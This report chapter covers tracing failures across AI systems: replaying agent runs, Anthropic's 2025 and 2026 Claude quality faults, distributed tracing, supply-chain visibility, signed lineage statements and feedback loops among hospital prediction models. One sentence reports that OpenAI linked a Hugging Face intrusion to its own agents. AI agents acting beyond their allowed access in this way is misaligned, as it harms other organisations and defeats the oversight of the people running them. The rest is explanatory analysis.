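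Experiments of this kind can give much clearer answers than reading logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite one called ChainSWE, in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the program to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier edits. The difference measures the damage done by inherited errors without anyone having to decide from a log which edit looked suspicious.

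In another experiment they cite, researchers showed a model the same wrong claim in identical words, presented either as its own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from elsewhere. How a system labels the source of a message can therefore affect whether an error spreads, and investigators could not see this effect in a log that omits the labels.

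DoVer is a debugging tool that applies the same idea to individual failures. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes how it tests a suspected cause by changing an intermediate state and checking whether the failure goes away. DoVer edits a plan or a message at a saved step and resumes the run from there. If a developer suspects that the orchestrator's plan sent a team to the wrong website, re-running with a different plan tests this more directly than rereading the log.

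But editing a message doesn't undo what the agents have done. If an agent deleted a file at step 10, removing that mistake from the log doesn't restore the file, so the other agents see a history in which it still exists. To find the full effect of the deletion, the investigator has to return the whole system to its state before the file was deleted.

The restored system may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a program that follows fixed rules and uses tools that sometimes fail at random. They saved it at 24 points, confirmed that each restored copy matched the saved state exactly, and let the copies run without changing anything. Of the 24 copies, 9 behaved differently from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time.

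The copies diverged from the original run because the saved state did not include the position of the random-number generator that determined which tool calls failed. The original had already used some of the generator's numbers, so the copies started from a different place in the sequence, and a call that had failed in the original could succeed in a copy. Five copies of the same state always matched one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the generator's position as well, every copy matched the original.

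These differences never changed the program's final grade, and the test involved no language model, so it doesn't show how often a faulty replay leads an investigator to blame the wrong agent. It still shows why an investigator should first re-run a failure without changing anything. If a team of agents succeeds 30% of the time when restarted with no correction, a single success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction made the difference.

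The accuracy scores for these methods do not measure whether developers repair their systems any faster. A method that names the wrong step and gives a convincing reason could waste more of a developer's time than it saves, and a trial would have to count that wasted time too.

Exact replay may be impossible if the agents use a language model on another company's servers, whose state the developer can't save. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried one such service and could not get an exact replay.

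## Faults at a model provider that reached other companies' products

A company that builds on another company's model depends on servers it cannot inspect. In August and September 2025, three faults in the servers that run Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, made some of its answers worse for weeks. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through cloud services run by Amazon (Bedrock) and Google (Vertex AI), and many customers put Claude's answers into their own products. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the causes in more technical detail than the company usually gives. It is Anthropic's own account, and there was no independent investigation like the one that followed the Tempe crash.

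### Three faults in one month

| Fault | Models | Dates | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing: ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August | New routing rules from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Corruption: unsuitable words received a high probability | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
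| Word selection: the likeliest word sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August | Rolled back on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing fault began when Anthropic's software sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers prepared for an upcoming version that could take a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among servers sent many more requests to this group. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

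| Service | Share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| Apparently Anthropic's own | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at its peak, from 12 August |
| Google Vertex AI | Under 0.0004%, 27 August to 16 September |

The share of users affected was much larger than the share of requests, because each user sends many requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the earlier ones.

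The corruption fault came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's own servers. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. Neither this fault nor the word-selection fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic published no percentages for either fault.

The word-selection fault had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random from the most likely ones.

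1. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the likeliest token, and they added a workaround.
2. The underlying cause was that some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so parts of the system could disagree about which token was likeliest.
3. In August 2025, the engineers released new code that corrected this disagreement, and removed the workaround.
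4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a different operation, a fast approximate search for the likeliest tokens. This search sometimes returned completely wrong results, and now they reached users.

Either keeping the workaround or repairing the search would have prevented the fault, so the workaround's removal and the faulty search both count as causes under the counterfactual test. Anthropic first rolled back its new code and later switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough to use.

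### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

By then the faults overlapped. They produced different symptoms on different services at different rates, which looked like a general, random decline. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the rise with the seemingly routine change in how they spread the work. Overlap can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Anthropic fixed the corruption fault on 2 September, but someone who had noticed only that answers were bad would have seen bad answers both before and after the fix.

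Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems users reported. The company checks new software with benchmarks and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. But Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss it. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary enough by chance to hide a small decline.

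Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those that customers have not reported. This protects customers, but it kept the engineers from seeing the failed answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Diagnosis required both those answers, which customers had, and Anthropic's server records.

Even with an example, the word-selection bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before or after the search and whether the engineers' debugging tools were on. The bug also appeared only at certain batch sizes. Servers generally process several users' requests together in a batch, so one customer's failure may have depended on how many requests others were sending. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code for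 that model as a precaution.

Afterwards, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its live servers and build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also said users' reports of specific changes had helped it isolate the faults.

### A similar episode in 2026

Some of the same difficulties returned within a year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes that made answers worse, the first two of which overlapped. This time the changes were in products built around the model: Claude Code, an assistant called Cowork, and the Agent SDK, which other developers use to build agents.

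- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. It wanted to shorten waits that made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept losing its reasons for what it had done. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
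- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. A wider set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The deletion bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage allowances faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored text. An investigator who sorted these complaints by symptom would have looked for two faults instead of one. The bug passed several code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated change suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

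Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it did intentionally lower the default effort, and users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The model itself was the same, so customers could learn little from its name about the output they would get. A firm that called the model directly through Anthropic's application programming interface (API) avoided all three changes, while a firm that used it through the Agent SDK may have been affected. The 2026 fixes came in numbered releases, so a developer could compare the date of a decline with the date of an update. Customers had no such release numbers for Anthropic's servers in 2025.

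### What a company downstream could see

Suppose a software company uses Sonnet 4 to answer 1,000 customer questions a day. Its staff normally find 5% of the answers bad, which is 50 a day. By chance, this number varies with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9.

In early August 2025, 0.8% of the requests, or 8 a day, go to the wrong servers. If half of those answers are bad, the company gets 4 bad answers from them instead of the usual 0.4. The increase of 3.6 a day is well within normal variation. Even if the company knew its normal rate exactly, it would need about 15 days of results before the increase reached two standard deviations. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers all day, as they did in the worst hour, the company would get 72 extra bad answers and the decline would be obvious.

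A company can notice an obvious decline and still not know its source. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a company whose document-search system starts giving worse answers after the company re-indexes its documents, tightens a filter and edits its prompt, all within two weeks. Its dashboards show normal speed and few errors because the model is still returning answers, even though they are worse. If the provider's servers had also changed in those two weeks, there would be a fourth possible cause that the company didn't know about.

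Retrying the question could also mislead the company. Because the routing was sticky, a retry in the same conversation would probably go to the same wrong server and fail again, as it would if the company's own prompt were at fault. A retry in a new conversation would probably succeed, making the first failure look random.

A better test would be to send the same questions through Anthropic's own service and through Bedrock, which had far fewer routing errors and neither of the other faults. But if 0.8% of new conversations went to the wrong servers, the company would have to start 373 conversations to have a 95% chance of reaching one of those servers at least once.

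Official notices would not have helped much in August either. On 9 September, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's status page, which reported that a fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. Anthropic later said that it began releasing the repair on 4 September and finished only by 16 September on its own service and by 18 September on Bedrock, so a company relying on the status page might reasonably have stopped checking answers for the fault too early. An update of 12 September in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. The percentages, including the 16% peak, came out on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

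Those percentages cover whole services, so the company can't use them to identify which of its own answers came from the wrong servers. Anthropic must have had routing records to calculate the percentages, but its postmortem gives customers no way to look up their requests. Without such a lookup, the company can't run a forward trace and warn the people who relied on those answers. The company's users have even less information, and may not know that the product uses Claude.

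### Following one request from service to service

Inside a single company, engineers handle this kind of problem with *distributed tracing*, which follows one request through all the programs that work on it.

1. The first program to receive the request creates a random *trace identifier*.
2. Each program records its piece of the work as a *span*, with its own identifier, a name, start and end times and any useful details.
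3. Each span except the first also records the identifier of its *parent span*, the piece of work that called it.
4. When a program calls another, it passes on the trace identifier and its own span identifier.
5. All the programs send their spans to a shared store, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent links to arrange them in a tree.

Programs written by different companies must agree on how to pass the identifiers. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard, which dates from 2020, puts them in a web header called traceparent, for example:

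00-5f2a9c0e7b1d4836a0c4e8f21b6d9735-c41e07ab93d2586f-01

The fields are the format version, the trace identifier, the caller's span identifier and a set of flags, one of which indicates that the caller may have recorded the trace.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies widely used software for producing spans and sets standard names for the details in them. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the provider, the model requested, the model that answered and the number of tokens used. Recording the prompt and the answer is optional because they may contain private data. At the end of 2025, OpenTelemetry still labelled these conventions as in development, so the names could change, as the provider field's name had that year.

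A single question to the company's help desk might produce this trace.

| Step | Run by | Span | Parent | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the question | Company | A | None | 0–2,400 |
| 2. Search the help pages | Company | B | A | 20–180 |
| 3. Send the prompt and wait for an answer | Company | C | A | 200–2,350 |
| 4. Choose a server and generate the answer | Provider | Not visible | Would be C | Somewhere within step 3 |

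The trace stops at step 3. The company can send the header to the provider, but the provider doesn't have to return its own spans. The standard also allows a service at the edge of a private network to discard the identifiers and start a new trace. In August 2025, span C would have contained the same model name and the same report of success whether the request had gone to the right server or the wrong one.

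A parent span also differs from a parent in the headers of Welder's Arc, which is a source of data. The prompt in step 3 includes the help pages found in step 2, but neither B nor C is the other's parent, because step 1 called both. Unless the company adds this link itself, the trace shows only the order of the calls, and an engineer has to guess that the pages affected the answer.

Cesarano and Monperrus want every answer to carry the identifiers of the model, prompt template, document index, filter and settings that produced it. The provider could contribute without revealing much by attaching an arbitrary label, such as "group 7", that changes with the group of servers and their software. OpenAI introduced such a field, system_fingerprint, in 2023. Staff at the invented help desk could then compare answers by label and would find that 4 of the 8 from one group were bad, compared with 5%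 elsewhere. If that group were normal, it would produce at least 4 bad answers out of 8 about once in 2,700 days. The company could have strong evidence of a provider fault on the first day, instead of weak evidence after 15 days.

### How far along the chain each company can see

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that a company may understand little about others only one or two steps away in its supply chain, even though its product depends on them. They call this limit the *accountability horizon*. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that is sold to universities and uses Amazon's facial recognition. A student whom the software fails to recognise would complain to the university, which may know only the software's maker.

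Suppliers, too, may not know everyone who depends on them. Amazon has a contract with the software maker but may not know which universities use the product, which makes those universities undeclared consumers from Amazon's position. The people affected by a problem may also work for a different organisation from the people who have records of its source. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

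The same limit applies to instructions. A model provider, the company that builds on the model and a reseller can each add a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation sees only its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that knowledge of risks is similarly divided among suppliers, and gives commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason they don't pass it on.

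Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) express this limit mathematically in *AI Supply Chains*. They draw the chain as a graph in which each model or dataset is a point linked to everything made directly from it. A company that can see m links upstream knows the suppliers within that distance and the connections between them. *Hidden interactions* are those involving suppliers further away.

In one example, a company trains a model on a public dataset, and a second company adapts the model with a specialised dataset. The second company can see one link upstream (m = 1), so it knows about the model and the specialised dataset. It cannot see that the makers of the specialised dataset took some of their data from the same public dataset, because that connection is two links away. The second company may therefore treat two overlapping sources as independent, and its adapted model may be overconfident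 about the material they share. If the company could see two links (m = 2), it would find the common source, just as an operator of Welder's Arc could discover that two alarms came from one telescope.

A help desk could have the same problem if it checked Claude's answers with a second company's product that also ran on Claude. The checker might then fail on the same day as Claude.

Hopkins and colleagues also define *dispersed control*, where a supplier makes a change that the company downstream cannot undo by altering its own part. The 2025 faults nearly fit this definition. A customer could not have sent its requests to the right servers by changing its prompt, but it could have moved to Bedrock if it had known where the fault was. Choosing a dated version of the model, which several providers offer, would not have helped, because Anthropic's errors were in the software around the model.

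Tracing further back also takes effort, because modern AI products have so many parts. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. These declared 4,664 direct dependencies and relied on 11,508 packages in total. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) offers categories to help organisations with little AI expertise list what they depend on. A hospital can use such a list to see that it uses a certain model, but it still has to rely on the supplier to find out what that model depends on.

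### Auditing the whole chain

Evaluators usually test either a model by itself or a finished application from the outside. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that evaluators should also audit the *cascade*, the way components affect one another between the model and the user. Their example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's service classifies the situation as a crisis. A language model then writes a response suited to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report. Each component might pass its own test. A test of the whole chatbot might expose the overreaction but would not identify the component that started it.

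The 2026 faults in Claude Code support this argument better than anything in the paper, which makes a proposal but reports no experiment. Anthropic reports that the limit on answer length caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Weeks of testing had shown no problem. Engineers found the damage by removing one line of the prompt at a time and running a broader set of tests, which amounts to a series of counterfactual re-runs. The deletion bug likewise involved an interaction between Claude Code's handling of past messages, the API and the model's reasoning feature.

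Anthropic could do this work because it controlled all the parts. An auditor of the mental health chatbot would need the cooperation of several companies, any of which might change its component before the audit was over. Neumann and Singh also expect AI agents to make the chain less predictable, since an agent may choose its tools and services while it works. An audit might therefore be out of date a day later. Publishing a detailed description of safety instructions could also help someone get around them, so Neumann and Singh suggest disclosing such details selectively.

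Even a thorough audit might not produce an explanation that reaches the user intact. In experiments on chains of models, Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations became less faithful as the chains grew longer and wider.

### Signed statements of lineage

Cesarano and Monperrus propose that suppliers exchange *lineage attestations*, signed statements about what a model or other product depends on. These would let others check certain facts about the upstream chain without seeing the supplier's secrets.

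Software makers already use signed statements for ordinary programs, usually in a format from a framework called in-toto, which *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes. A statement has a *subject* (the item it is about, usually identified by a hash), a *predicate type* (the kind of claim) and a *predicate* (the claim itself), and the maker signs all of it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses this format for claims about a model's training data, code, settings and hardware. Because the statement contains the model file's hash, a company that downloads the file can confirm that the claims are about that exact file.

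A statement can also keep details hidden until someone needs them. Suppose a model maker trained on 12 datasets. It hashes each dataset's name together with a secret random number, then signs the list of hashes. If a dispute arises, it can reveal one name and its random number to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and checks it against the signed list. Without the random numbers, anyone could hash the names of well-known datasets and look for matches.

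A *zero-knowledge proof* proves something about hidden information without revealing it. *VeriSBOM* (2026) applies such proofs to a *software bill of materials*, the list of components in a program, so that customers can verify components that the supplier keeps hidden. In principle, a model maker could use the method to prove that no dataset on its signed list was on a public list of withdrawn datasets, but not that the signed list was complete.

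In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, but, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, no software linked the collection to those models. Signed statements from the models' makers would have made it possible to trace the collection to those models with a search.

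A customer of a hosted model never receives the model file, so it can't compare the file's hash with a signed statement. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing each answer instead.

1. The customer asks for an attestation and includes a random number.
2. The provider converts the request to a standard form and calculates its hash.
3. It also hashes the answer. If the answer arrives in pieces, each new hash includes the previous one, so a missing, added or reordered piece changes the final hash.
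4. It signs the two hashes together and attaches the signature to the answer.
5. The customer recalculates the hashes from its own copies and checks the signature.

If a trusted intermediary changes the request, for example by adding instructions, it signs a receipt for the change. Guan mainly wants to expose intermediaries that secretly alter requests or misrepresent which model they use. He cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services claiming to provide well-known models. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints the auditors tested failed a check of the model's identity.

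Guan notes that the signature connects a particular request to a particular answer but does not establish which model produced the answer or whether the provider added a hidden prompt. In August 2025, Anthropic could have put a valid signature on an answer from the wrong server. The signed statement would also have needed to include the server's configuration, and somebody would still have had to discover that this configuration gave worse answers.

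### Cost, confidentiality and adoption

Calculating a signature takes little computing, but keeping the records it covers takes more work. A provider would have to give every model, prompt, filter and server configuration a version number and attach the right ones to each answer. Cesarano and Monperrus say mainstream systems do not yet do this. Zero-knowledge proofs require much more computing than ordinary signatures.

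An outsider can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and confirming that the result is identical. This method can't verify a signed statement about how a model was trained, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different models. An attacker who takes over the training servers can sign a false statement that looks genuine. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using ordinary checks for the steps that can be repeated exactly, such as preparing the data, and reserving special controls for the training itself. They also argue that in-toto can't represent a model with several parents. This seems too strong, since *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses in-toto statements to record datasets, code and software together.

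Suppliers also have reason to withhold records to protect trade secrets and, depending on their legal duties, to limit possible liability. Licences for training data may forbid disclosure too. Sharing hashes instead of the details helps with trade secrets and licences, but protects less against liability because a court might order the supplier to reveal the details.

Adoption may be the hardest part. A backward trace ends at the first supplier that issues no statement, so early adopters do all the work and get little in return. Guan tested his design only with a simulated provider and intermediaries. Even simple records are scarce. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study that found that information about the origins of models on Hugging Face was often incomplete and rarely signed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have documented few of the relationships between the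 organisations involved.

Cesarano and Monperrus expect that contracts or regulation will eventually have to require some disclosures. A large customer might be able to negotiate for them. Cobbe and colleagues observe that smaller customers usually have to accept a provider's standard contract. These customers are unlikely to get signed statements unless the provider offers them to everyone.

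## AI outputs in hospital records that clinicians and other models rely on

AI systems in a hospital can affect one another without exchanging messages. Suppose a model calculates a patient's risk of kidney injury, and a doctor sees a high score, gives fluids and stops a drug that strains the kidneys. The next day's blood tests are better than they would have been. A second model uses those tests to estimate the patient's risk of death, and a year later the hospital retrains both models on records that include this patient.

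The first model's score influenced a doctor's treatment decision, the treatment changed the patient's blood test results, and the second model read those results. Software that traces requests between programs would miss this link and show only two unrelated programs reading the same database. Checking the data for errors wouldn't reveal the link either, because the results are accurate. The hospital has no record that they reflect a treatment the first model prompted.

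### Why a successful warning can look like a false alarm

In an invented example, 1,000 patients share a pattern of test results, and 40% of them would die under the usual care. A model flags them all. Doctors act on 80% of the alerts, and acting prevents half the deaths among those patients. The death rate in the records is then

r × (1 − a × e) = 0.40 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.24,

where r is the risk without the model, a is the share of alerts that doctors act on, and e is the share of deaths that acting prevents.

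| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 400 | 240 |
| Survived | 600 | 760 |

The alerts saved 160 of the 760 survivors, and the other 600 would have lived anyway. The records show an alert followed by survival for all 760. Someone who judged the model from these records would conclude that the share of correct alerts had fallen from 40% to 24%, although the model's estimate of the untreated risk was exactly right.

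If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will assign the pattern a 24% risk. Because the alert threshold is 30%, it will stop flagging these patients. Doctors will stop giving the extra treatment, and deaths will go back up to 400. The next retraining may restore the alerts and start the cycle again.

Including treatments in the training data solves only part of the problem, because doctors treat sicker patients more, and a model can learn to associate treatment with higher risk. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the level of lactate in the blood. Doctors order lactate tests when they suspect sepsis, so the model learns to associate the order itself with sepsis. If the hospital starts ordering the test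 more often for everyone, the model becomes less accurate even though patients' health hasn't changed.

A harmful prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors withhold a burdensome treatment from patients whom a model expects to die soon, those patients may die sooner, and the records will seem to confirm the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved in the journal *Patterns* in 2025 that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could therefore keep a model that shortens patients' lives and stop using one that saves lives.

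### Three simulations in intensive care

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues tried to estimate how much damage these loops could do. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care.

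| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| 2. A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| 3. A hospital introduces both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

*Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. If a mortality model starts with a specificity of 80% and 9,000 of the hospital's patients survive, it raises 1,800 false alarms. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes the losses in the first scenario as relative to the starting value. If that is correct, specificity falls to between 73% and 49%, and the false alarms rise to between about 2,450 and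 4,600.

A failure is hardest to trace in the second scenario. The team that builds the mortality model may never have heard of the kidney model, and the training data may not mention it. The kidney model would also influence any other model that the hospital trained on the same records. This is the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described, though here the influence passes through doctors and patients.

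Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that preserved the models' performance in every case. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Vaid recommending that hospitals track the people affected by predictions. He also warned of a "model-eat-model world" in which one carelessly deployed model can spoil others.

This was an early result from a simulation. The size of the losses depends on how often doctors follow an alert and how well their response works (a and e in the example above), and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The models used only tables of intensive care data, so the percentages can't be applied to a model that reads X-rays or writes notes.

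### Evidence from working hospitals

Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop in a working hospital, from the first alert to a retrained model, but there is good evidence for one part of it: doctors' own decisions leak into a model's predictions. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* on a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large maker of hospital record software, using about 77,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When they counted predictions up to the point where a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the model scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they counted only the predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing.

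An earlier test of the same model at a large academic centre gave a similar figure, 0.63. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. If the score rises because a doctor has ordered a blood culture, the alert reflects that doctor's own suspicion. Treating it as a second opinion would be the same mistake as an operator of Welder's Arc counting two alarms from one telescope as independent.

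The definition of the outcome a model predicts can also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and that models trained on the old definition then performed erratically against the new one. An investigator who compares a model's scores with later diagnoses needs to know which definition the doctors used.

A hospital can keep a model's predictions from affecting patient outcomes by running the model silently, without showing doctors the results. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions* describes a planned study of heart failure patients in which researchers would hide the predictions from doctors and compare them with what happened. The researchers accepted that this could not show how well the model would perform once doctors acted on it. A hospital could test that by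 withholding alerts for a random share of patients and comparing the two groups, but this would be hard to defend if the staff already believed that the alerts saved lives.

An easier step is to keep both the AI's output and the human decision that followed. Records from WISeR, a US Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, show why this is useful. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay based on press reports and on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest, which brought the total to 84%. They therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This isn't an error rate, because some of the 38 may have been cases that the AI simply passed to a person. A database of final decisions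 would contain only the 84%, and a model trained on it would learn the combined result of the AI and its reviewers.

### Marking an entry that AI produced

An AI system can write directly into a patient's record, for example by summarising a consultation or suggesting a diagnosis. A later reader may mistake the entry for a clinician's. *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking such entries, published by HL7, a standards organisation for health data. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's current format for exchanging records. It divides a record into *resources*, such as a test result, a care plan or a patient's details.

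The guide provides two levels of information. The first is a label, the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which software puts in the security field at the top of a resource. All resources have this field in the same place, so a program can find the label without interpreting the rest of the resource. If AI produced only part of a resource, such as the diagnosis at the end of a report, the software can label just that part.

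The second level is a *provenance record*, a separate resource with links much like those of the W3C's PROV vocabulary. It can contain:

- the entry or entries it describes, and the time when they were made;
- the AI system, with its maker, model and version, and a link to a *model card*, a document describing the model's training and limits;
- any person who checked the output;
- the prompt and the patient data that the AI received;
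- other systems involved, such as an automatic check for unacceptable wording.

The version number matters because, as with Claude Code, a product can change while its name stays the same.

### One test result, followed through

In one of HL7's examples, a clinic receives a laboratory report as a PDF. An AI system reads the file and creates structured entries for a patient, Alton Walsh, and his HbA1c, a test of average blood sugar over roughly three months. The values and system names below are invented to show what happens if the AI reads 6.8% as 8.6%.

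| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Test result | HbA1c, 8.6% |
| Label on the result | AIAST |
| Provenance: target | The test result |
| Provenance: author | LabReader, version 2.3, with a link to its model card |
| Provenance: verifier | A nurse at the clinic |
| Provenance: sources | The PDF and the prompt given to LabReader |

A diabetes model then reads the 8.6% and recommends a stronger drug. A doctor who doubts the recommendation can trace it back:

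1. The provenance record of the recommendation lists the test result as a source.
2. The label on the test result tells the doctor that AI had a part in it.
3. A search for provenance records whose target is this result finds the one in the table.
4. That record leads to the PDF, in which the doctor can read 6.8%.

If the clinic later finds that version 2.3 often swaps digits, it can search for every provenance record that names this version as an author. It can then find recommendations that used any of the affected results. If the maker of the diabetes model doesn't also write provenance records, the backward trace fails at its first step and the forward trace ends at the test results.

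The provenance record points to the test result, but the result doesn't point back to it, so the label is useful for prompting readers to look for the record. A program can request a result and its provenance together, or store one inside the other. If another hospital receives only the labelled result, its doctors will know that AI was involved but will have to ask the clinic for everything else.

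The "verifier" field shows that a person verified an output, but not what they checked. The nurse in the example may have checked the patient's name and missed the number, and the field would be the same. This is a risk because HL7 suggests that readers may be able to examine an output less closely if a person has verified it. It would be safer to record what the person checked and whether they had the PDF open at the time.

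### What the label leaves out

HL7 defines AI broadly enough to include any computer logic that might change how someone downstream understands the data, and it wants even simple calculations to be observable. A reader learns little from a label that covers both a unit conversion and a diagnosis written entirely by a language model. If most entries had this label, clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. HL7 has added codes for context, such as whether a clinician reviewed the output. These should help if software makers use them consistently.

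Recording more detail also has drawbacks. HL7 describes a full account of the process as very verbose and says it may not be justified after a model's initial period of use. Yet the 2025 faults at Anthropic began in models that had been in service for months. Recorded prompts may also contain private patient information, so the clinic has to protect the provenance as carefully as the record itself.

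The guide, as software makers are likely to apply it, can't fix the feedback loop that Vaid and colleagues simulated. In the kidney example, a doctor ordered the fluids and a laboratory measured the blood. AI produced neither entry, so neither would normally carry the label. To record the AI's role, the software would have to list the risk score as a source of the doctor's order. Even then, someone would have to decide how long the treatment affected later tests. The hospital would also need to record the alerts that doctors saw and ignored, because comparing treated and untreated patients depends on them.

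### A guide still on trial

The guide was still provisional in 2026. According to *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), HL7 members were due to vote on it around the turn of the year, and developers were due to try it at a testing event in January. HL7 marked the ballot version for trial use and noted that no official version existed yet. By late July, the working copy was titled as a first trial standard, but HL7 still described it as "not an authorized publication".

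There are few signs of adoption. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) announced in January that the guide uses its model card, but no hospital appears to have reported using the labels in routine care. The guide also covers only FHIR, while many organisations still exchange records in HL7's older formats. A program that converts a labelled result into one of these formats may drop the label, leaving an entry that looks as if a person wrote it.

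### US rules on describing predictive tools

US regulators took another approach and required a description of each tool. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, so nearly all have it. From January 2025, software that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 *source attributes*. These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the maker would monitor it.

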